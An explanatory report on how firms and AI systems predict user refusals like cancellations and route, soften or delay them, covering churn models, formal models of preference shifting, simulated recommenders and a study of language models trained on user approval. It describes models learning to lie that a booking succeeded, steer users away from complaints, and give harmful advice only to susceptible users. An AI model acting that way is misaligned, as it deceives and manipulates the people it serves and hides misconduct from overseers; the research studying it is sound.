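# Preference shaping by predictive systems: how a predicted refusal is routed, softened or delayed before it is voiced

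## What it means to act on a refusal before it is voiced

Companies that sell subscriptions, apps and other continuing services use software to estimate which customers are about to leave. Marketers call the leaving "churn" and the estimate a churn score, and a firm wants the score so that it can act before the customer leaves. One vendor's guide, Batch's *How to Identify and Retain Customers at Risk of Cancelling Their Subscription*, says firms can find likely cancellers "and act before it happens". Software could in principle also estimate who will complain, opt out of data collection or object to an argument.

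Suppose a woman who pays monthly for a music service is thinking of leaving. She has told nobody, but a model estimates a 70% chance that she will cancel next month. The firm can find and fix the fault that annoys her, such as an app that keeps losing her playlists. It can also leave her alone, offer her a discount, or move the cancel button three menus down. Or it can ask how she likes the service and, if she sounds annoyed, send her to a private feedback form while happier customers get a link to the public review page.

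When a firm predicts that a customer will cancel, it may do better to leave her alone. For years firms waited for the cancellation call and then gave callers whatever they wanted, as the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza recalls in Columbia Business School's *Some customers are best left alone*. Now they spend heavily on contacting customers before they try to cancel, and Ascarza's research suggests that with some customers they would do better not to. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a retention campaign increased churn, apparently because it reduced customers' inertia and drew their attention to how they had been using the service. The firm needs to know whether contact would change what a customer does (marketers call this uplift), which is different from her risk of leaving.

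A refusal here means any act of saying no to a system or to whoever runs it, whether by declining, objecting, complaining, opting out, cancelling or leaving. The 70% is a predicted refusal. It becomes a voiced refusal when she presses the button or writes the email, even if nothing has happened yet as a result. Routing a refusal means sending it somewhere it counts for less, which is the purpose of the private form. Softening it means weakening it with an argument, an emotional appeal, a discount or a new framing. Delaying it means postponing when she makes it or when it takes effect, as the buried cancel button does. Fixing the playlists does none of these, because it addresses her reason for saying no.

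The firm has an inferred preference, a conclusion about what she wants that a person or software has drawn from her clicks, listening time or silence. She has not yet given an expressed preference, which is what she says she wants in words, ratings or settings. Systems learn from both kinds. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should treat manipulation by AI, gives recommender systems as an example of learning from behaviour. Its example of learning from stated preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output.

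### How a refusal score is made

Records of past behaviour go in, past refusals serve as labels, a probability comes out, and a threshold turns the probability into an action.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Early Is Early Enough?*, built such a model from the public records of KKBox, a music subscription service. The inputs included each customer's age, city, plan, plan price, automatic renewal setting and daily listening logs. Using old transactions, they labelled a customer as churned if she had made no valid renewal within 30 days of her subscription running out. An algorithm that combines many small decision trees then found which patterns in the inputs were associated with that label. Given a new customer's records, the model returns a number between 0 and 1.

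Listening habits added little to predictions of who would leave. Among about a million subscribers who had reached a renewal decision at six months or later, profile and contract details alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.878, and adding 120 days of behaviour raised it only to 0.901. (ROC-AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Auto-renewal explains much of this result. The 72% of customers who began on automatic renewal churned at a rate of 1.55%, while the 28% who renewed by hand churned at 25.9% and made up 86.6% of everyone who left.

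This complicates the idea of a predicted refusal, because doing nothing ends a manual-renewal contract but continues an automatic one. So a good part of the score depends on how a customer's contract treats her silence and has little to do with her opinion of the service. Behavioural data did improve prediction more among manual renewers, raising the same measure from 0.64 to 0.71.

Customers without a contract never formally cancel, so labelling one as a churner is a guess. In *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification*, Mufti, Hammad and colleagues (2026) analysed some 400,000 bookings at an on-demand car wash. They summarised 30 days of each customer's behaviour in 40 numbers and labelled the customer a churner if they did nothing that counted as activity in the next 30 days. Their model got 87.6% of cases right. But the median customer had made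 two bookings in four months, and someone who spent a month abroad gets the same label as someone who switched to a rival. The model predicts inactivity well, but it is unclear how much of that inactivity is refusal.

Commercial products let a firm apply the same method by filling in a form. Microsoft's *Predict subscription churn* documents a tool in which the firm enters how many days after a subscription ends it considers the customer lost, and how many days ahead it wants to predict. The tool then gives each customer a probability of leaving and a yes-or-no label, with the cutoff at 0.5 unless the firm changes it. The music subscriber, at 70%, would be above the default cutoff. In the documentation's example, the owner of a coffee subscription business wants to identify customers who might leave so that it can offer them a discount.

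Google Analytics, which measures traffic on websites and apps, sets its cutoff differently. Google's *[GA4] Predictive metrics* defines churn probability as the chance that a user who was active in the last seven days will not be active in the next seven. The tool needs at least 1,000 returning users who left and 1,000 who did not before it can train a model, and it then rescores every active user daily. The ready-made list of likely churners in Google's *Predictive audiences* takes everyone above the 80th percentile. Because this cutoff is a rank, the tool will flag about a fifth of a service's users however many are likely to leave. Google suggests approaching these people with special offers and reminders of what the business provides, and the list goes automatically to any advertising accounts that the firm has linked.

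Thresholds can also be graded. Recurly's *Churn propensity modeling* describes a scale from 1 to 10 that lets a merchant match the intervention to the risk. The score is updated at each new engagement event and every five days of inactivity.

A 70% score is high by the standards of the field. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) describes a prediction tournament in which even customers in the riskiest tenth had only about a 4% chance of leaving. Even a good score doesn't explain why she wants to leave. Demographic variables may predict leaving but rarely cause it. In a phone company's model, extra charges for going over a plan's limit may predict departures in general, even though a particular customer at risk has never paid one. Some vendors also sell a guess at the reason. Cleeng's *How does the churn prediction model work* describes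 a model that predicts a reason as well as a probability for each subscriber, so that the firm can choose the right message. A firm needs the reason if it wants to fix her playlists, but the score is enough if it wants to make the cancel button harder to find.

### Four stages of a no

It matters a good deal how far along she is when the firm steps in.

1. The no has not formed. She is content, or has not thought about it.
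2. The no has formed but she has not voiced it. She has more or less decided, and the firm has heard nothing.
3. She has voiced the no but it is not yet effective. She has pressed cancel, and a retention offer, a phone call or a notice period still stands between her and the end of the subscription.
4. The no is effective. The subscription is over.

Ascarza and colleagues describe a similar sequence in marketing. They call action "pre-emptive" when the customer has shown no sign of losing interest, as when a games company offers her a new game while she is still busy with the old one. "Proactive" action follows a model's prediction that she may leave, "reactive" action comes while she is leaving, and "win-back" comes after she has gone. Reactive campaigns need no prediction, because the customer who calls to cancel identifies herself. They are expensive, though, and customers learn that threatening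 to leave gets them a better offer. An offer that comes too early may be irrelevant to the customer or may start her thinking about leaving.

The two sequences do not match exactly. The model's prediction is based on her behaviour, so a 70% chance of refusal could mean that she has decided or that people like her usually decide around now. A proactive campaign therefore reaches both people who have already decided and people who have never considered refusing.

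Some refusals are never voiced. Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie (2018), in *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye*, studied a daily-deals website and a performing arts organisation, where customers could either unsubscribe from emails or just ignore them. They fitted a statistical model that sorts customers into hidden states, which they named "engaged", "at risk" and "silently gone". Customers who went on to unsubscribe had been opening more of the firm's emails than others, though they rarely clicked on anything inside. Those who left silently did so very early, seldom opened an email and almost never unsubscribed, and the firm's usual messages were very unlikely to bring them back. A firm that treats falling activity as its only warning will miss customers who are getting fed up but still opening its emails.

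Most of the evidence about what systems do with refusals concerns those that people have voiced but that have not yet taken effect. This is probably because researchers can observe what follows, such as a cancellation page or a chatbot's reply to a goodbye. Evidence about unvoiced refusals is thinner. Ascarza and colleagues complained that researchers had put an "inordinate amount of effort" into predicting churn, while work on how customers respond to retention programmes was scarce. With any study, it helps to ask whether the person had already said no when the system acted, and whether the system acted on a prediction about that person or treated everyone the same way. For example, a cancellation page that is equally difficult for all customers provides evidence about friction but not about prediction.

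### Where a predicted cancellation fits in Kerr and Earle's scheme

In *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption* (2013), the legal scholars Kerr and Earle sort predictions by purpose. A consequential prediction anticipates what will follow from a person's action, generally for that person's benefit, as when a lawyer tells a client what the courts will probably do so that the client can stay out of trouble. A preferential prediction anticipates what someone will like in order to sell it to her. Their examples are iTunes Genius choosing songs, Amazon recommending books and Google personalising search. A preemptive prediction is meant to narrow a person's future options, usually from the standpoint of a state or company that wants to prevent something. Their examples include no-fly lists, software that helps decide how much supervision a parolee needs, and employers who search data for candidates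 where they once relied on CVs and interviews.

Kerr and Earle are concerned with preemptive predictions. Before no-fly lists, a person whom officials thought risky could still board a plane unless the government had grounds to believe that she was committing an offence. With the list, they write, "Prediction simply replaces the need for proof." They read the presumption of innocence and due process as limits on what an institution may assume about someone without evidence tested in her presence and with her participation. Companies have a milder duty to give their customers information, a hearing, answers to questions and redress. A preemptive decision that nobody can see bypasses these protections. Kerr and Earle therefore conclude that people must be able to scrutinise and contest such predictions, particularly where important life chances depend on them.

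Kerr and Earle do not place a predicted cancellation in any of their three classes, although a draft of the essay mentions customer retention among the things that algorithms anticipate. The prediction looks preferential because it concerns what she likes, but it also looks preemptive because the firm wants to forestall something she may do. It could even be consequential, if the firm used it on her behalf and told her that she was paying for a service she had stopped using. The classes depend on the purpose of a prediction, so the 70% belongs to none of them until the firm acts on it. A discount gives her one more option. A buried cancel button makes an existing option harder to use, which is preemptive even though a music service cannot forbid her to leave. The private form is harder to classify, because she can still complain but fewer people will hear it.

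Their remedy does not quite fit her case. A traveller on a no-fly list has no obvious way to disprove the prediction, whereas the subscriber can disprove hers just by staying. She would want to contest the firm's decision to put her cancel button three menus deep because of her score, but she cannot do that without knowing that the score exists. The firm has a commercial reason not to tell her, because (if the plan-recommendation experiment is any guide) drawing her attention to her own habits might prompt her to leave. I think this reason for secrecy makes the demand for scrutiny stronger.

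### Preference shaping and pre-emption

A test that looks for lost options will miss one important case. Suppose the firm's software finds out what keeps her listening, and after some months she likes the service more than she used to. She has every option that she had before and has stopped wanting to leave. This is preference shaping: changing what a person wants, as distinct from serving or obstructing what she wants already. Pre-emption leaves her wanting to go but not saying so, because the exit was hard to find or the moment passed. (The marketers' "pre-emptive" timing is something else, and refers only to acting early.)

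If a subscriber paid in November and again in December, the firm's payment records can't show whether she changed her mind about cancelling or still wanted to cancel but was kept from doing so. To find out, somebody would have to ask her, or make cancelling easy and see whether she does it. Softening a refusal can have either effect. A good argument may change her mind, while an emotional appeal may make her feel too guilty to cancel even though she still wants to. A discount arguably does neither, since it lowers the price without changing her tastes.

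*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) treats preference change as a side effect of the behaviour change that AI systems bring about, and separates permissible preference change from manipulation. If preference change is such a side effect, pre-empting a refusal can also change the preference behind it. A subscriber who stays for a year because she could not find the cancel button may get used to the service and end up wanting it. Conversely, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that a system may distort a preference now and harmfully change behaviour only much later. Counting only next month's cancellations would miss that effect.

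## Formal models and simulations of systems that change what users want

Preference shaping can happen without anyone deciding to do it, unlike a music service's buried cancel button, which somebody chose to hide. If a firm trains software to raise listening time, and listening time rises when people's tastes move in a certain direction, training will favour recommendations that move tastes that way.

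In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settles on the pattern of actions (a "policy") that collects the most reward. On a music service, the actions are recommendations, and the reward might be a click, a minute of listening or a thumbs-up. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A service may have more content for one taste than for another, and people with a strong preference may engage more than people without one. The software therefore collects more reward from a subscriber whose tastes drift towards the well-stocked part of the catalogue. The usual measures of engagement include her extra clicks but not the change in her tastes.

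Refusals cut off such a system's reward. In an example with invented numbers, a subscriber listens for 30 minutes a session and has a 10% chance of leaving for good after each one. On average she will have 10 sessions (1 divided by 0.10), or 300 minutes. If the chance of leaving falls to 8%, the average rises to 12.5 sessions, or 375 minutes, although she enjoys each session as much as before. If the chance of leaving stayed at 10%, the firm would need her to listen for 37.5 minutes a session to get the same gain. A reward that adds up minutes rises by the same amount for a given drop in the exit rate, whether the drop came from a hidden button, a message that made her feel guilty or a change in what she wants.

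A system can benefit from predicting a refusal without computing a churn score. A reinforcement learner estimates how much reward will follow each action, and that estimate will be lower for actions that tend to come before a user leaves. The predicted refusal may exist only as an unlabelled part of that estimate.

### A model in which wants can move

The standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning is the Markov Decision Process. It has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed function with a family of functions. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process is

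$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a "cognitive state" of the user, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges the system's actions. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score a user in cognitive state $\theta$ gives the system for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and reaching state $s_{t+1}$. $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the joint probability of the next state of the world and her next cognitive state. Because this probability depends on $a_t$, an action can change how she judges later actions.

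A person in one cognitive state can also score what the system might do to her in another state. She can in effect refuse certain content in advance by saying now that she would not want it even if she came to like it.

In the main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper, a system can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In that natural state, Bob scores exposure at -100 and wants the system never to do it, even if he were to become a believer. Once influenced, he scores it at +100 and always wants it. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity, because no policy is best by both sets of scores.

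Now let the system maximise the sum of Bob's scores, each taken from Bob as he is at that moment. Over $H$ steps of constant exposure, the first step earns -100 and the other $H-1$ earn +100 each:

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Inaction also earns reward, apparently 10 per step or $10H$ over $H$ steps, judging by an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. At that rate, inaction earns 20 over two steps, while exposure earns 0. Over three steps, exposure earns 100 and inaction 30, and over ten steps, exposure earns 800 and inaction 100. From three steps upwards, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he began by refusing.

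Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, the case for converting Bob because he will be happier depends on two disputed assumptions: that a person's welfare at different times adds up, and that a point awarded by natural Bob is worth as much as a point awarded by influenced Bob. Natural Bob can't protect himself by scoring more harshly, because each time he lowered his -100, influenced Bob could raise his +100 in response, without end.

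Another of their examples is harder to defend in this way. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in her altered state. Both versions of her would rather the system left her alone. But influence puts her in the altered state and keeps her there, where both scores are higher, so the system collects the most reward by influencing her at every step except the last. Over ten steps this earns 185, compared with 50 for respecting her refusal.

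### Whose judgement counts

Real-time reward sums $R_{\theta_t}$, the score a person gives each step in her frame of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise something close to this sum, because each click reflects the user's frame of mind when she clicks.

An alternative is initial reward, which sums $R_{\theta_0}$ and so judges everything by what the user wanted at the start. A developer does roughly this by learning a person's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them. This protects Bob in his natural state, because the best policy is now to do nothing. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would convert him again, overriding what he now wants. Carroll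 and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because a locked-in Bob will repeat that he likes things as they are.

Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from the wants it is supposed to respect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his original ambition keeps encouraging him to write even after he has become a poet and scores each step at -10.

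Measuring a system's influence on someone requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use how the person's cognitive states would have evolved under an inaction policy. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for that objective makes the person's preferences evolve differently from this baseline. The definition includes side effects, so it doesn't require showing that the system aimed to change those preferences. It does require some idea of what inaction would be, which is hard to specify for a service that has to put its songs in some order.

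They use this baseline to compare eight notions of alignment, each an answer to whose scores a system should maximise. The table gives the best policy under each notion for Bob and for Derek.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
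| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing if he starts out natural, influence if he starts out a believer | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been under inaction | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with a ban on altering how his wants evolve | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing while he is natural, influence while he is a believer | Influence |
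| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to change what a person wants, because only the person's preferences at the end count. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots to it, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

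Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD spare both men, and they do so by prescribing inaction. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, requires that every version of the person score the policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \text{ for all } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that version $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{noop}$ is inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some version without making another worse off. Some influence does pass. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so a push in either direction is acceptable. But where the versions disagree sharply, as Bob's do, inaction may be all that is left.

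The drawback of this caution is clear in an example whose numbers match Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and a digital personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but energised Diana is glad of it and would want it again, even on days when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge her and that Bob's system should leave him alone. No formula that uses only the states, actions and scores can give both answers, because those are the same in the two cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score changes in their own wants might help tell such cases apart.

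A subscriber's later satisfaction can't show whether a firm was right to influence her before she refused. A retention team could compare itself to Diana's trainer and say that a subscriber with a 70% churn score will be glad she stayed. It might well be right about that, but Bob is also glad after being influenced.

### How far ahead the system plans

In Bob's case, influencing him increases the system's reward only from the third step. A system that planned two steps ahead would not try to influence him, which suggests that a short planning horizon could be a simple safeguard.

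In the subscriber illustration, too, the further ahead a system plans, the more it gains from making an exit less likely. A system that looks one session ahead gains nothing by lowering the subscriber's chance of leaving from 10% to 8%, because that session takes place anyway. Over two sessions, the expected number of sessions rises only from 1.90 to 1.92. Over ten, it rises from about 6.5 to 7.1, and with no limit it rises from 10 to 12.5.

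Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon makes influence optimal in a simple class of models, where outcomes are certain and the person has two cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. The result holds if the best long-run average reward is higher after influence than under any policy that leaves the person as she was. A short horizon can also keep a system from learning slow kinds of influence, since the system can't learn a ten-step plan from five-step episodes.

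But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead serves it every time, while one that accounts for the later disillusionment doesn't. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also warn, as a hypothetical, that a horizon long enough to remove clickbait might be long enough for a system to learn how to form addictive habits in users. No single horizon length is therefore safe for every kind of influence.

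This may matter little if deployed recommenders don't plan. The Bob calculation doesn't apply to a system that picks each song by the chance of an immediate click. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that recommenders have traditionally been short-sighted, but described optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend.

The objection is weaker when the quantity that a system predicts one step ahead is itself long-term. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which they report chose videos in 2016 to maximise watch time over a whole session. In such a system, a model estimates for each candidate video how much the user will watch from then until the session ends. The system shows the video with the highest estimate, and engineers retrain the model on what users then did. Repeating these steps improves the policy a little each round, and is a standard procedure in reinforcement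 learning. Under ideal conditions, it reaches the same policy as long-term planning would. In practice, the estimates are rough, users and content change, and platforms filter and reorder their lists for variety. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect.

A system can choose each recommendation for its predicted effect on whether a subscriber will cancel within the next month. Such a system plans only one recommendation at a time, but it has a horizon of at least a month.

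More recent work models systems that don't plan. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a contextual bandit, a type of algorithm common in news and music services that learns from feedback after each recommendation. The algorithm assumes that a user's tastes are fixed, but in their model tastes move towards whatever it recommends. They derive where the algorithm and users end up on average. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what the population likes, but algorithms that rely more on what has worked and try fewer new things can polarise users. The model assumes that tastes drift towards recommendations, so the paper can't show that real tastes do. But it weakens the idea that a short horizon is enough to protect users, because the system in the model changes them without any incentive to do so.

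### Simulated audiences for recommenders

The calculations so far show which policy would earn the most reward. Researchers have built artificial users to test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find that policy.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender learns that changing a user's preferences or opinions will earn it more reward later. The paper begins with two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but the students will respond differently to an article about federal politics. An accurate diagram of the process therefore needs a hidden variable for what each user cares about, with an arrow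 from each recommendation to that variable and another from the variable to the next click. The system can then influence future clicks by changing the user's opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender of political content that used Q-learning, a basic algorithm that continually estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations so that they would accept later ones that matched their new views. In this report's terms, ignoring an article is a small refusal, and the algorithm reduced refusals by first changing users' views.

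The result depends on how the simulated readers react. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, notes that the tampering appears when exposure to opposing political views makes the simulated users more polarised. Bail and colleagues had reported such an effect among social media users in 2018. If real readers mostly don't react like that, the algorithm can't use the effect to polarise them. Sparr extended the simulation to deliberate manipulation by rewarding some systems for polarising users and others for doing the reverse. The simulated users could also drop out, which makes his set-up closer to the problem of cancellation. He says he isn't trying to prove that anyone is doing this now, or even that current systems could.

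The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues gives the clearest numbers. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. At each step, a user saw a list of items and was more likely to pick one that matched her preferences well. Her preferences then moved towards ones she expected to be easier to satisfy with what the system was likely to show her. The rule for this shift came from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users with preferences around 80 and 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there.

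Researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a second version of each with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They measured the shifts by estimating how much the chosen items would have appealed to users with their original preferences, and to users with the preferences they would have developed under a recommender that picked at random, which stood in for having no system at all.

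| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to original preferences | Appeal to preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-range | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-range, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-range system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users into one region of the circle, where they chose things they would, on average, have slightly disliked at the start. The short-sighted system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-range system stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted. Its engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the short-sighted system got without a penalty, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

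They also tested whether a firm could detect such shifts before releasing a system. They trained a model on 7,500 histories of what simulated users had seen and picked, and used it to predict how preferences would shift under a new recommender. The model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the score of the worst one, a long-range recommender without the penalty. It predicted a total of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor using this method could tell which of two systems shifted people more but might badly underestimate by how much.

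Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that this may not happen in every real setting. They had little choice but to use artificial users, because a real person's true preferences can't be observed and compared with an estimate. The simulated users also picked something at every step and could not quit. The study therefore covers preference shaping, but not recommenders that keep people from leaving without changing their tastes.

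### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot has more ways to prevent a refusal than a recommender, because it can argue, reassure and lie. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a language model on its users' approval.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on those ratings, then repeated the cycle with more conversations. The conversations began from 128,000 situations of four kinds: users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, wanted help with a booking, asked whether to try something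 harmful for the first time, or asked about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users had said they were drawn to them. The political chatbot agreed strongly with whatever view it detected. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, the model learned to leave out the bad consequences. Williams and colleagues concede that this last scenario is unrealistic, because they arranged for users who took the harmful step to enjoy it and to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

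The booking scenario comes closest to a system that acts on a refusal before anyone voices it. The booking tool always failed, the user couldn't see this, and a chatbot that admitted the error tended to get a thumbs-down. In training, the model learned three ways to avoid the complaint. It lied that the booking had gone through, cast doubt on the trip (for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather), or carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details. Casting doubt is an attempt at preference shaping, since a user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to complain. Asking for more details delays the complaint. The lie prevents it until the user finds out, which she never did because conversations in this scenario lasted only two turns. A real traveller would find out at the airport, and a system trained on a rating she gave a week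 later might learn different behaviour.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so in a further experiment Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Another model wrote those users backgrounds that implied gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot. The other users had backgrounds that implied independence, and they rated good advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them.

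The model acted on an estimate of how each user would respond. Most users would have marked down bad advice, so they kept getting good advice. The harm fell on people who were unlikely to object. If real systems behave this way, complaints and ratings will be poor warning signs, because the people who would complain never see the behaviour.

Attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also let the models reason in private. This reasoning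 showed some signs of deliberate strategy, but it was mostly distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real users. Williams and colleagues argue that a developer need only believe that a small minority of people give approval in exploitable ways. That is plausible, but the 2% finding also depends on the model being able to recognise those people. In the simulation, another model wrote their gullibility into the background text, and real users seldom describe themselves that way. A chatbot that remembers many of someone's conversations might or might not pick up weaker cues. Language models also played the users, so the experiment shows what earns approval from a model imitating a gullible person rather than from a real person.

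The premise that developers train on user feedback looks sound. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes many models as being repeatedly retrained on new batches of feedback, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as a sign of the risk. The paper extends the concern to users who deliberately game the feedback to change what a model tells everyone else. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India instead of simulated users. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and behaviour change.

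Neither work addresses whether a chatbot trained on real people's approval would learn to single out the susceptible ones. A direct test would be hard to run ethically, because if the chatbot did learn this, the experiment would harm the people it was meant to protect.

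## Experiments on whether recommendations change preferences

Simulated users change their tastes because they are programmed to, but real people's tastes may not change. Researchers have therefore altered what people see and measured what they then like, believe or choose. These experiments test the more basic question of whether preference shaping works on real people. None of them used software that acted on a predicted refusal.

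A recommendation can change what people choose without changing what they prefer. If a music service moves a jazz album to the top of the screen and a subscriber plays it, she may like jazz no better than before. One way to find out is to restore the old screen. If she then goes looking for jazz, her taste has probably changed, but if she returns to her old albums, the service changed only her choice. Few of the experiments include a step like this.

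### Predicted ratings as anchors

Some services show customers a predicted rating for an item, say 4.5 stars out of 5, and later ask for their own rating. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call "anchoring". In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether predicted ratings cause anchoring. They ran three laboratory experiments. In the first two, participants watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. The researchers had altered the predicted ratings that participants saw, and participants' own ratings shifted towards the altered ones.

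This result is interesting because the viewers had just watched the programme and shouldn't have needed a prediction, whereas someone who hasn't seen it has good reason to rely on one. It is unclear whether the viewers enjoyed the programme more, or enjoyed it just as much and used the displayed number as a hint about what four stars means. A rating can't distinguish between these explanations, though offering them the next episode might.

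Either way, the altered rating goes back into the data from which the system learns. Suppose a viewer would have rated a programme $r$ if she had seen no prediction. The system shows her $p$, and her rating moves a fraction $k$ of the way towards it. She reports

$$r + k(p - r)$$

In a hypothetical example, if her unprompted rating is 3 stars, the prediction is 4.5 and $k$ is 0.3, she reports 3.45. The prediction was off by 1.5 stars, but comparing it with her reported rating gives an error of only 1.05. In this simple model, the measured error is always $(1-k)$ times the true error, so a system appears more accurate the more it sways its users. Her reported rating then helps train the next version to predict what she and people like her will enjoy.

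A low rating is a mild refusal, and showing a customer an inflated predicted rating can soften it before she gives it. A firm doesn't need to know who is likely to be disappointed, because it can show everyone a prediction half a star too high. If it later searches the ratings for unhappy customers, it will miss some whose ratings the prediction raised.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studies a similar feedback loop with clicks in place of stars. It reports the effect named in its title from experiments with hundreds of people and rankings that updated in response to their activity. But a ranking can shift towards extreme content even if no participant changes her mind, because people who already hold strong views can push it there by clicking.

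### AI summaries and AI-written explanations

Words can also act as anchors. Amazon's product pages summarise customer reviews in an AI-written paragraph that begins "Customers say". Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants saw the product description first, then the AI summary and some customer reviews, one after the other, in either order. At each stage they said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers made favourable and unfavourable versions of the summaries by reversing the claims in real ones, so that a camera's fast autofocus became slow.

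People's opinions moved towards the summary, and unfavourable summaries had more effect than favourable ones. Wang and colleagues had expected the summaries to outweigh the reviews, but when the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Order mattered most, with summaries having more influence when people read them first, though reviews had about the same influence in either position. A favourable summary at the top of a page may therefore do little to offset angry reviews if shoppers read on, but it could strongly influence those who read only the summary.

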